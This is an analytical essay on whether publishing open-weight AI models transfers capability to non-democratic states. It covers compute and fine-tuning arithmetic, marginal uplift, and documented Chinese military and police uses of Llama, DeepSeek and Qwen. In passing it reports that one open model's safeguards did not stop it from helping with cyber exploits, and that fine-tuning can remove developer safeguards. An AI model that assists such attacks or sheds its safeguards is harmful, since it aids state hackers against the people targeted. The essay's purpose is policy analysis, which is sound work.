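# Open-weight AI models, non-democratic governments and the case for democratic leadership in AI

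## Open-weight models and the two claims in dispute

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public. That includes armies, police forces and intelligence services, even in states where voters, courts and newspapers have little power over them. Two claims about open-weight models recur in AI policy, usually together. The first is that publishing powerful models transfers capability to non-democratic governments. The second is that the leading AI should come from responsible developers in democracies. The two claims need different evidence, and a person can hold either without the other.

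### What a developer publishes

A trained language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Kimi K3, the July 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. That is about four and a half bits per weight, and it fits on a portable hard drive.

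A model's weights are numbers set during training. The program predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its prediction with the real fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments, called tokens. Training takes most of the money, chips and expertise. Running the finished model, called inference, doesn't change the weights. The computer uses them to process the user's text and produce one token, then repeats until the answer is complete. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training does, but a large model still needs powerful hardware, and a ministry that has the file but no suitable chips can't run it. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models require specialised hardware while others fit on a personal device.

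Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data to fit it to a task. A developer might use it to add a language that the original data covered badly, and a police force might fine-tune a model on its own case files. Fine-tuning usually takes far less knowledge and computing power than training from scratch, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, and the agency expected the gap to widen. This matters to the dispute because anyone who downloads a model's weights can adapt it without repeating the original training. They can also use fine-tuning to remove the safeguards that the developer trained in.

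Distillation also trains one model with the help of another, but it requires only the second model's outputs, not its weights. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. Keeping weights private therefore makes copying harder but does not prevent it. Distillation can be legitimate, and Hedlin wants the leading American laboratories to sell the right to do it. It can also happen against the owner's will. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another US House committee, cited federal findings that major Chinese developers had harvested the outputs of American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

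The alternative to an open-weight model is a hosted model, whose weights stay on the developer's computers. Users reach it over the internet, through a web page or an API (a channel through which other software sends requests), and the developer can monitor their use and cut them off. Most frontier models, meaning the most capable in existence at a given time, are hosted. According to NTIA, publishing a model's weights changes three things. Outsiders can customise the model in ways the developer did not plan. They can run it on their own or rented machines without sharing data with the developer, which hospitals and banks value for the same reason an intelligence service would. The developer also can no longer see how the model is used or stop that use. Removing the file from Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, does not delete copies already made. The French company Mistral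 AI released one model, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party who could take it down.

Many developers sell hosted access to models whose weights they have also published. For questions about state users, such a model counts as open-weight because a government that loses its account can run the downloaded weights instead.

"Open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things, although press reports use them interchangeably. In software, open source traditionally means that the public can study, change and redistribute the code, and in science the term also covers data and methods. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code, so users can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. This is a serious gap for a scientist who wants to check the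 developer's work, but it hardly matters to a military that wants a working tool, which can run the model from the weights. Some licences forbid particular uses, but someone who has the weights can still run the model in breach of those terms. Meta's licence forbade military use, and *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce.

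According to the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, more than half of all commercially available foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many applications) were open-weight in 2025, with developers in the United States, China and France in the lead.

### Which governments

It is easy to say whether most of the states in this dispute are "non-democratic", but the term is contested in borderline cases. Two yearly indices draw the line in somewhat different places.

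V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, collects judgements from more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses V-Dem's data to sort countries into four regime types. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but they lack the fairness or the freedom of expression and association needed to count as democratic. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, along with civil liberties and equality before the law. The report counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, but 21 countries are so close to the line that the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

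Analysts at the American nonprofit Freedom House answer 25 questions about each country and award up to four points per question, for a maximum of 100 (Freedom House, 2026). Ten questions concern political rights and fifteen concern civil liberties. The two totals, weighted equally, determine whether a country is rated Free, Partly Free or Not Free. A separate label, "electoral democracy", requires at least 7 of the 12 points for the electoral process, 20 of the 40 for political rights and 30 of the 60 for civil liberties. An extra question on forced demographic change can only subtract points, which is why China's political rights score is minus 2.

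| State | Regime type in 2025 (Nord and colleagues) | Score out of 100 and status (Freedom House) |
|---|---|---|
| China | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free |
| North Korea | Closed autocracy | 3, Not Free |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free |
| Bahrain | Closed autocracy | 12, Not Free |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | 18, Not Free |
| Oman | Closed autocracy | 24, Not Free |
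| Qatar | Closed autocracy | 25, Not Free |
| Kuwait | Closed autocracy | 30, Not Free |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 12, Not Free |
| Iran | Electoral autocracy | 10, Not Free |
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | 48, Partly Free |
| Ukraine | Electoral autocracy | 51, Partly Free |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 62, Partly Free |
| United States | Electoral democracy | 81, Free |

The scores come from Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*. The indices agree on China, North Korea, Russia, Iran and the six Gulf monarchies. They seem to disagree on India, Ukraine and Singapore, but some of the difference arises because Freedom House has a middle category, while the first index's four regime types class every country as either a democracy or an autocracy. A cautious rule is to call a state non-democratic only when the first index classes it as an autocracy and Freedom House rates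 it Not Free. That rule covers the ten states at the top of the table, as well as Egypt, Türkiye and Vietnam. It excludes India, which would otherwise dominate any count by population.

"Democracies" in this debate very often means American companies, so the state of American democracy matters too. Nord and colleagues moved the United States from liberal to electoral democracy for 2025, the first time in over fifty years that it has not been rated a liberal democracy, and found the steepest fall in the legislature's power to constrain the president. The change in Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) is milder, with the country losing three points but remaining Free. By either measure it is still a democracy. But the ability of American institutions to check the executive can change, and an argument for American leadership has to account for that.

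Regime type is a stand-in for accountability, which is the ability of voters, courts, legislatures, the press or others to learn what a government does and to stop or punish it. The dispute depends on accountability, but Freedom House rates the freedoms that individuals enjoy, "rather than governments or government performance per se", and neither index separately measures how well a parliament supervises its intelligence agencies. In a country with a low score, probably nobody outside the government could stop a police force from misusing a model, and that may also be true in a country with a high score.

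Finally, a governmental actor is a military, police force, intelligence service or other state body, or a firm working on its behalf. Firms are the hardest to classify. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner describe leading Chinese developers as dependent on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. Subsidy alone does not make a company a governmental actor, since many Western chipmakers also receive it. A company with a contract to build software for an army is a governmental actor with respect to that software. The committees devote an annex to what they see as such a connection between the developer Zhipu and the cyber force of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Private criminals fall outside the definition. In the autumn of 2026, hackers broke into South Korean banks, reportedly with a Chinese open-source tool running on a model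 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The break-ins showed that published models help attackers, but they are relevant to governments' use of such models only if the hackers worked for a government.

Most of the evidence concerns China because of its capacity to build AI models. By a count that Hedlin cites, the United States produced 59 significant AI models in 2025 and China 35, while France and the United Kingdom produced one each. Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese as well. China is therefore a major publisher of these models as well as a potential user, whereas older versions of the debate assumed that American companies would publish them and Chinese ministries would download them. The Chinese government gains little from the publication of a Chinese model that it could have obtained by asking. The governments of Iran, Russia and North Korea may gain a good deal from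 it, and so may a Gulf monarchy that has money and computing power but no comparable developer. Those states are therefore relevant even where there is little public evidence about them.

### Two claims

The transfer claim is that publishing powerful models gives non-democratic governments capabilities they would otherwise lack or get later. If an army uses a published model but already had a substitute, meaning another model that serves the purpose about as well, the release changed little. The claim is therefore about marginal uplift, which is what a release adds to a user's capability beyond the substitutes the user already has or would soon get. NTIA took a similar approach to the risks of open models in general, comparing them with the risks from existing technologies, including hosted models. Supporting the transfer claim requires evidence that a government uses an open-weight model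 and evidence of what it would have used instead.

The leadership claim is that responsible developers in democracies should build and hold the most capable AI first. Measurement alone cannot settle it, because it is a claim about what should happen. It depends on how different holders would behave and how much being first matters. In the strongest version, being first brings a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let the holder overpower all rivals. In more modest versions, it lets the holder set technical standards or gives time to build defences. All of these versions can be true even if nobody publishes any model weights.

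Either the transfer claim or the leadership claim can be true when the other is false. A laboratory in a democracy might publish a model that transcribes and searches telephone calls in forty languages, and a dictator's secret police might download it. If they had no comparable tool and no prospect of getting one, the transfer claim is true of this release. It is still true if the laboratory's own government would abuse a lead in AI so badly that nobody should want it ahead, which would make the leadership claim false. In a second case, the laboratory and its government are trustworthy, but a local firm already sells the secret police an equally good tool. The release then transfers nothing that matters, yet there may be excellent reasons to want the laboratory, rather than the dictator's supplier, to build the next and much stronger model first.

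Participants in the debate combine the two claims in different ways. Hedlin wants American leadership and concludes that American developers should publish more open-weight models, because a ban would leave the market to Chinese ones. The House committees also want American leadership, but they mainly fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models, whereas the transfer claim concerns capability moving to China. Where the committees do allege such a transfer, they attribute it to distillation from American models, which decisions about publishing weights do not directly control. A reader who groups all of this under "the danger of open models" will misjudge what each piece of evidence supports.

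### From Llama to the House report

The current dispute began in February 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model, Llama, and copies spread over file-sharing networks within about a week. Reports of Chinese military researchers building on Llama followed in 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that Özcan and colleagues class as comparable to a closed model OpenAI announced at about the same time. After that, it was hard to maintain that China could only borrow. On 17 July 2026 Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which it called the world's largest open-weight system, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, according to Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*. An industry letter on open models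 appeared the same month. On 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the two House committees published their joint report, announced in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The committees had examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool, which between them used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and inventory, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

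## What a state gains from published weights

A release transfers capability to a government actor when it lets that actor do some task better, sooner or more cheaply than it otherwise could have. Anyone who claims that a transfer happened therefore has to name the actor, the task, the date and what the actor could have done without the release. "Kimi K3 strengthened Russia" is too vague to check. An invented example of a claim that could be checked is that, from August 2026, Kimi K3 let Russian military intelligence break into foreign networks faster than it could have with the models, tools and staff it already had.

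### From a file to a working tool

Downloading a model takes an internet connection and a disk, but a lack of expertise or affordable computing can still stop people from using it, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. A state also needs data that fit the task and an organisation that acts on the output. For example, a model that flags suspicious payments does not help a tax police force that lacks digital payment records or whose investigators ignore the flags.

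A ministry that wants to run Kimi K3 doesn't have to write its own software, because free software for running it was ready on the day Moonshot published the weights, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). Setting it up can still take some troubleshooting. One user posted a deployment report on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page after trying to run the model on two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each. vLLM had a loading bug that filled the chips' memory, and SGLang worked only after the user corrected the network settings and moved some temporary files. A good engineer would get past these problems quickly, but a ministry without one would have to hire a contractor.

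*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes potential misusers of a model by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Some of the scales come from research on terrorism, and the top levels for organisation and money start at a hundred members and ten million dollars. Nearly every national government reaches both, so technical skill and infrastructure are more useful for comparing governments. Zhang's infrastructure scale separates equipment that an actor owns from equipment that it borrows from someone who can take it back. A secret police force that runs a downloaded model on rented foreign servers no longer depends on the model's developer, but the servers' owner can still cut off its access.

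Armies also have to keep a model working after they install it. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (Dahlgren, 2024) is about the US Department of Defense, but its arguments would appeal to any military. Models in defence systems may need retuning as conditions change, and a vendor of closed models is unlikely to give its weights to a competing contractor to do this. With published weights, any contractor can retune the model on the military's own computers. The military still has to keep paying for that work, and a model that a government downloads and then neglects may become less useful every year.

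### What adapting and running a model takes

A language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original matrix W alone and trains a correction to add to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

adapted matrix = W + B × A

If W has n_out rows and n_in columns, then B has n_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n_in columns. The engineer chooses r, the rank. The adapter contains r × (n_in + n_out) trainable numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives this formula, with rank 8 as its example. Full fine-tuning of a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix trains 26,214,400 numbers. A rank-8 adapter trains 8 × (5,120 + 5,120) = 81,920, about 0.3% as many.

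Memory use falls by much less, because the computer still has to hold the frozen original. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports 10,000 times fewer trained numbers but only a threefold saving in memory. The adapted models did as well as fully fine-tuned ones, or better. Chinese researchers cheaply adapted Llama to build ChatBIT, a military tool. An adapter fits a model to a job, but with 81,920 numbers per matrix it is unlikely to turn a weak model into a strong one.

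The memory needed to run a model, in bytes, is roughly the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. A model with 13 billion weights at 16 bits needs 26 GB, and one with 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits needs 1.4 TB. Actual 4-bit files tend to be about a tenth larger because developers store some parts more precisely. Kimi K3's file is 1.56 TB, and *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 60.8 GiB, where the formula gives 54.5. The computer also needs memory for the text it is processing. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). This reduces the arithmetic but hardly reduces the memory needed, since the next token may use different weights.

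These numbers are encouraging for a police department. A single H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, which is plenty to run the 13-billion-weight model and train an adapter for it on the department's case files without the files leaving the building. Dahlgren adds that in 2024 open models dominated the rankings for embeddings, which let a computer search documents by meaning. That would help detectives, since much of their work is searching documents. The department's main difficulties are probably the state of its records and its lack of engineers.

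A front-line unit can't carry 1.4 TB of chip memory, but the smaller model needs only 6.5 GB at 4 bits per weight and runs on a laptop. Headquarters can retrain that model centrally and send out only the changes, as an adapter. If the model has forty layers and headquarters adapts two 5,120 by 5,120 matrices in each, the whole adapter has about 6.6 million numbers and takes up 13 MB. A slow radio link of 64 kilobits per second could deliver it in under half an hour, whereas the full 26 GB model would take more than five weeks.

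A national intelligence service can afford the large model, so its constraint is the volume of messages it can process. The user with sixteen H200 chips got about 147 tokens per second out of Kimi K3 across 54 simultaneous requests, or 12.7 million tokens a day. If the model spends 500 tokens thinking about and summarising each intercepted message, it can process about 25,000 messages a day, which would suit an office of analysts. A million messages a day would take forty such installations, or 640 chips. This estimate is high, because output was still rising at 54 requests and newer chips run the model faster. A sensible service would also filter the messages with a small model first. Even so, a state would need a great many chips as well as the free weights to read everyone's messages with a frontier model.

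### The 2024 argument about chips

The best-known official version of the transfer claim is the chapter *Geopolitical Considerations* in NTIA's July 2024 report. At the time, many American open-weight models were better than most closed models built elsewhere. NTIA reasoned that developers in "countries of concern" could start from an American model without paying to train one, and that their governments could spend the saved subsidies on talent or other technologies. Developers could also learn from the published designs. NTIA cited a comment that leading Chinese laboratories had applied Llama's architecture and training process to reach similar performance. Armies and intelligence services could run the models where networks were poor, without any American company seeing them do so.

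The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, partly to slow the training of models with military uses. Publishing the weights of a model trained on such chips partly defeats the restriction, because a rival can download the model without having to buy the chips.

A state that downloads a model's weights doesn't need chips to train the model, but it still needs chips to run it. NTIA called the marginal effect of open models on military and intelligence research "unknown". It also noted that state-affiliated hackers had used OpenAI's closed models, which suggests that adversaries may choose closed models even when open ones are available. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them for the time being.

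The argument no longer holds in its original form, because its main premise has failed. In November 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking and found that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the global open-weight frontier. Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models on popular benchmarks in July 2026, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). By November the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner were complaining that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wanted. China also depends less on foreign chips than it did. Fortune (2026) reports that the Chinese internet company Meituan trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese-made chips.

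A Chinese developer would now save almost nothing by using an American release weaker than Kimi K3. The 2024 argument would apply again if an American release were far ahead of Kimi K3. A government that can't train a large model at all still saves money by using published weights, but those weights are likely to be Chinese.

### Marginal uplift

Kapoor and colleagues supplied the standard approach to this question. They define marginal risk as the additional risk that open models pose to society compared with closed models, older technology or some other stated baseline. They say an analyst should name the threat and the actor, describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, show what open models add, assess how easily defenders could respond, and state the uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete.

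They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools, including programs that feed software odd inputs until it breaks. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images, because fine-tuned open models let non-experts produce pictures of specific people. Both judgements were about the models of early 2024, and the one on software flaws needs redoing whenever models improve.

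Marginal uplift applies the same subtraction to one user. It is what the user can do with the published weights minus what they could do with the best available substitute. NTIA insisted that, when deciding whether to restrict a future release, the baseline must include the weights that are already public, which others often forget.

How much a state gains from published weights depends on which models it could already use, as a test of Kimi K3 shows. The British and American government testing institutes ran models against a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, according to TechInformed, against step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model for such work. The leading American models averaged 28.5. A hacking unit that relies on public weights has therefore gained six steps (not equal units, since later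 steps are harder), while a unit with dependable access to the leading American models has gained none. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also puts Kimi K3 significantly below the latest frontier models.

However, dependable access is a hard condition to meet. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits or attacks. A hosted model is a poor substitute, no matter how capable, if it refuses the job or its developer reports the customer.

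The baseline should also include the user's own staff, but most published measurements are of limited help with this. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only ordinary internet search. Governments can hire virologists, so the result is weak evidence of how much the models would help them. Zhang also collected the descriptions of misusers in the safety policies of twelve AI developers. Most concern novices, small groups or experts of unstated affiliation, and only Google DeepMind's explicitly mentions state actors.

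### Other routes to the same capability

To say what a state would have done without a release, one has to know its other options.

| Route | What the state has to supply | Who can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading published weights | Chips to run the model, engineers | Nobody, once it has a copy, except suppliers of chips |
| Domestic development | Many more chips, data, researchers, months of work | Suppliers of chips |
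| Theft of weights | Skilled hackers or an insider, chips to run the model | The developer, until the theft succeeds |
| Distillation | Many accounts, a model of its own to train | The developer of the stronger model |
| Hosted access through intermediaries | Money and front companies | The developer or the intermediary |
| Another country's release | The same as for any published weights | That country, for future models only |

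A rich state that can get chips can develop its own model. South Korea's state-backed A.X K2 has 688 billion weights, and its developers planned the main training run around 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). That is about 860,000 chip-hours, and failed experiments and salaries would add to the expense. A Gulf monarchy could easily pay for this. Iran and North Korea would struggle to obtain the chips, so a published model of that size spares them the expense and, more importantly, the need to get those chips. Domestic development can also depend on foreign hardware. The US government alleges that Moonshot bought restricted Nvidia chips and rented foreign data centres for Kimi K3, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*.

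A state that steals weights can get a model that no one has published, possibly the best in the world. Zhang summarises a five-grade scale from the research organisation RAND that ranks attempts to steal weights. The second grade is a single competent professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000, and the fifth is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable state hacking agencies. Few governments can mount an operation of that kind, and those few have less to gain than everyone else from a published model that trails the frontier.

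Distillation needs less daring, and American officials and companies say it is common. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using 25,000 fake accounts to distil its Claude models. The White House official Michael Kratsios claimed, without giving evidence, that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse on cyber exploits than the American leaders, though this is still conjecture. If it does, copying from outputs passes on some abilities better than others, and an intelligence service might not get the ones it wants. A state with no model of its own can also combine the routes by downloading a model and training it on a stronger model's answers.

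Hosted access through a front company is the cheapest way for a state to use the best models, and the state needs no chips of its own. It suits a propaganda office better than a spy agency, because the developer can read the requests and close the account.

That leaves other countries' releases, which for most non-democratic governments now means China's, and these may not continue. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for openness and, in the same speech, for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these aims. If Beijing stopped publication, Iran and Russia would keep Kimi K3 but not get its successors, while Chinese agencies could still ask for them. American releases would then matter far more to Iran and Russia than they do now, when a close substitute is usually available to download.

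### Two hard cases

An interior ministry that downloaded Kimi K3 but had no suitable chips would have gained nothing yet by the definition above. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). But the ministry could use a compressed version that needs fewer chips, since volunteers and companies compress published models. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* reduces most of the model to 2.5 bits per weight so that it fits on one server with eight H200 chips, presumably with some loss of quality.

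The ministry could also pay another company to run the model. At launch, Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which was not cheap for a Chinese model. Because the weights are public, other companies can offer the same service, and no single company can cut off the ministry's access. A release can therefore strengthen a government that never runs the model itself.

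A state could also keep the weights until it gets the chips to run them, since the file doesn't expire. But better models will probably be freely available by then, so the stored copy would mostly be useful if publication had stopped.

The opposite case is a weak model that runs on a drone. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of published models whose two smallest members, with 0.9 and 3.7 billion parameters, take up 2.2 GB and 10 GB before compression. They are far from the frontier, and NTIA's 2024 report excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from its scope. But a drone can't reach a hosted model, however good, while the enemy is jamming its radio link. The alternatives to a small language model are therefore other programs that fit on board, such as specialised software for navigation and for recognising targets. An army that already has good software of this kind may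 gain little from a small language model, unless it wants a drone to follow plain-language orders offline, in which case it may gain a lot.

Small published models are also plentiful, so measuring the marginal uplift from each one can understate what a state gains from all of them. If a dozen similar models are already public, the thirteenth adds about nothing, as did the twelfth, yet an army with none of them might be noticeably worse off. Each developer can truthfully call its own release harmless even though the releases together transfer something substantial.

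## Documented uses by militaries, police and intelligence services

Armies and spy agencies rarely announce what software they run, so most public evidence about their use of open-weight models comes from Chinese research papers, patent applications and purchasing notices. A paper shows that somebody tried an idea, usually in a laboratory. A patent application may describe a system that nobody has built. A purchasing notice shows that a unit intended to buy a product, but the product may never have arrived or may have worked badly. In very few public cases is there clear evidence that soldiers, police officers or spies used the model in their work.

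### Llama in Chinese military research

The best-known case is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence. Researchers from the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, built it with colleagues from civilian universities and described it in a paper in June 2024. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, according to a Reuters investigation published in Dawn (*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, 2024). *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports, citing their paper, that they used low-rank adaptation, so the training was probably cheap.

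The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a public chatbot that American academics had also built on Llama. ChatBIT scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases a model's answer shares with a reference answer. This is weak evidence of ability, because fine-tuning on military dialogue could raise the scores just by making the model's wording more similar to that dialogue. In one of the researchers' examples, Vicuna answered a question about the US Army Research Laboratory incorrectly, while ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, which an analyst could also have learned about from the laboratory's website.

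In March 2023, Vicuna's developers announced that their model had reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as scored by GPT-4. The figure has since been misreported as 90% of GPT-4's performance and wrongly attributed to ChatBIT.

Sources also disagree about which Llama the researchers used. Dawn and RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) name Llama 2. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence for the security company Recorded Future, writes only "Llama 13B". Cheung names Llama 2 but describes a model that Meta introduced in February 2023 and trained on one trillion tokens, which fits the original Llama. The difference matters a little because Meta offered Llama 2 to the public, while the original reached the public through a leak. If ChatBIT's builders started from the original, their model may have depended on that leak rather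 than on a decision to publish.

The paper does not specify whether ChatBIT entered service. ChatBIT's developers hoped to extend it to strategic planning, training and command decisions, but Haver notes that they also warned that current language models invent too much for direct use in open-source intelligence, the analysis of public information. Meta called the use unauthorised and the model outdated. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, compared the 100,000 records with the trillions of tokens in a normal training run and called them a drop in the ocean. That comparison is unfair, because the trillions go into the original training, which ChatBIT inherited from Llama. Fine-tuning needs far less data, and Vicuna's developers used only about 70,000 conversations. Pineau's doubt that so little data could add much new ability is better founded.

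The other Llama cases from 2024 are further from use. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker, tested Llama 2 in a simulation of air combat in which an aircraft jams enemy radar to protect itself. Llama 2 chose the overall jamming settings, and a second program, trained by trial and error, adjusted the jamming from moment to moment as the enemy reacted. According to Cheung, the combination raised reward scores, which researchers define to measure the program's performance, by roughly 25 to 31%. A 25% higher score doesn't mean that 25% more aircraft would survive, and a simulated radar may be much easier to jam than a real one.

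Engineers at an institute of NORINCO, a state-owned arms maker, worked on computer-generated forces, the software-controlled units that fight in war games. In their design, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 makes the broad decisions for a simulated unit and supplies varied scripts for its behaviour, so that the unit adapts to terrain and its opponent. Cheung gives no measured result for this work. It is far from being a weapon, though it might make training more realistic.

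Local police in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, explored using language models for office work and for predicting trouble. Llama was meant to extract the important facts from reports, summarise incidents and sort them by type, drawing on crime records, social media posts and surveillance transcripts. Chinese researchers complained that Llama's training data were too general and contained too little Chinese. Cheung's account of Yueqing and the AVIC experiment describes studies and a simulation, although its heading calls the models "deployed".

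### The move to DeepSeek and Qwen

NORINCO's projects illustrate how quickly Chinese developers displaced Meta. Its engineers presented the Llama 2 war-game design in August 2024. In October another NORINCO institute applied for a patent on an intelligence model based on ChatGLM, an open model family from Zhipu and Tsinghua University. In February 2025 NORINCO unveiled the P60, an autonomous combat-support vehicle that travels at 50 kilometres an hour and runs on DeepSeek, according to a Reuters review in the Taipei Times (2025). Public accounts don't describe DeepSeek's role in the vehicle. Large language models are slow and poorly suited to steering, so DeepSeek may only interpret orders.

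The ChatGLM patent is the most ambitious of these documents. Its inventors propose to collect five types of intelligence: public information, reports from human sources, intercepted signals, maps and imagery, and technical data on weapons. They would turn this material into nine datasets, have military specialists check the examples, and fine-tune the model to help at every stage from planning how to collect intelligence to evaluating it. The Chinese patent office granted the patent in May 2025, but inventors can patent a system without proving that it is useful in the field. Haver did not test the technical claims in such documents and warns that people who build or sell these tools have reason to exaggerate.

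Purchasing notices are better evidence of demand, because a unit has to decide what it wants before issuing one. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most were for small sums and gave suppliers three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. The PLA published them partly to attract companies that had never worked for it. The requests include no classified purchases or major weapons systems. They are also hard for outsiders to check, since the originals have gone offline and the researchers withhold references to individual documents.

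DeepSeek appears often in the procurement notices from 2025. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that indicated use of its models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months that explicitly called for DeepSeek-based tools. The PLA's platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so these documents are a tiny share of its purchases. They are a larger share of its AI purchases, and the count excludes classified purchases.

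Two later sources describe individual notices. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) draws on thousands of PLA documents. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026) summarises the records in the joint report by two US House committees. The four 2025 notices in the table come from McFaul and Bresnick, and the others come from IANS.

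| Date | What the PLA unit asked for | Models it named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model on a military office network, for local adaptation | Zhipu's GLM |
| March 2025 | A range for practising cyber operations, in Anhui province | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B |
| August 2025 | Translation, document drafting, flight path analysis and comparison of images | DeepSeek |
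| 2025 | Command and control of a group of unmanned vehicles | DeepSeek |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | Qwen, DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Development of software and AI agents on a network without internet | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| July 2026 | A cyber range | DeepSeek |

McFaul and Bresnick give no date for the request about unmanned vehicles, so 2025 is only the most likely year. The two cyber ranges may be one project, since both notices specify "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", and anyone adding up the American reports could count it twice. A cyber range is a closed environment where personnel practise on computer systems, and the House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick also found a request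 for DeepSeek in propaganda and "psychological attack" systems. They conclude that the PLA "is deploying" Chinese commercial models, but their evidence is weaker than that because a request doesn't show that anything was delivered. Elsewhere they acknowledge that such documents can't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

The May 2026 notice best shows why the PLA wants weights. A unit on a network without internet access can't use a hosted model. The notice also names models from four competing developers, which suggests that losing any one of them would do the project little harm.

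### Claims about results

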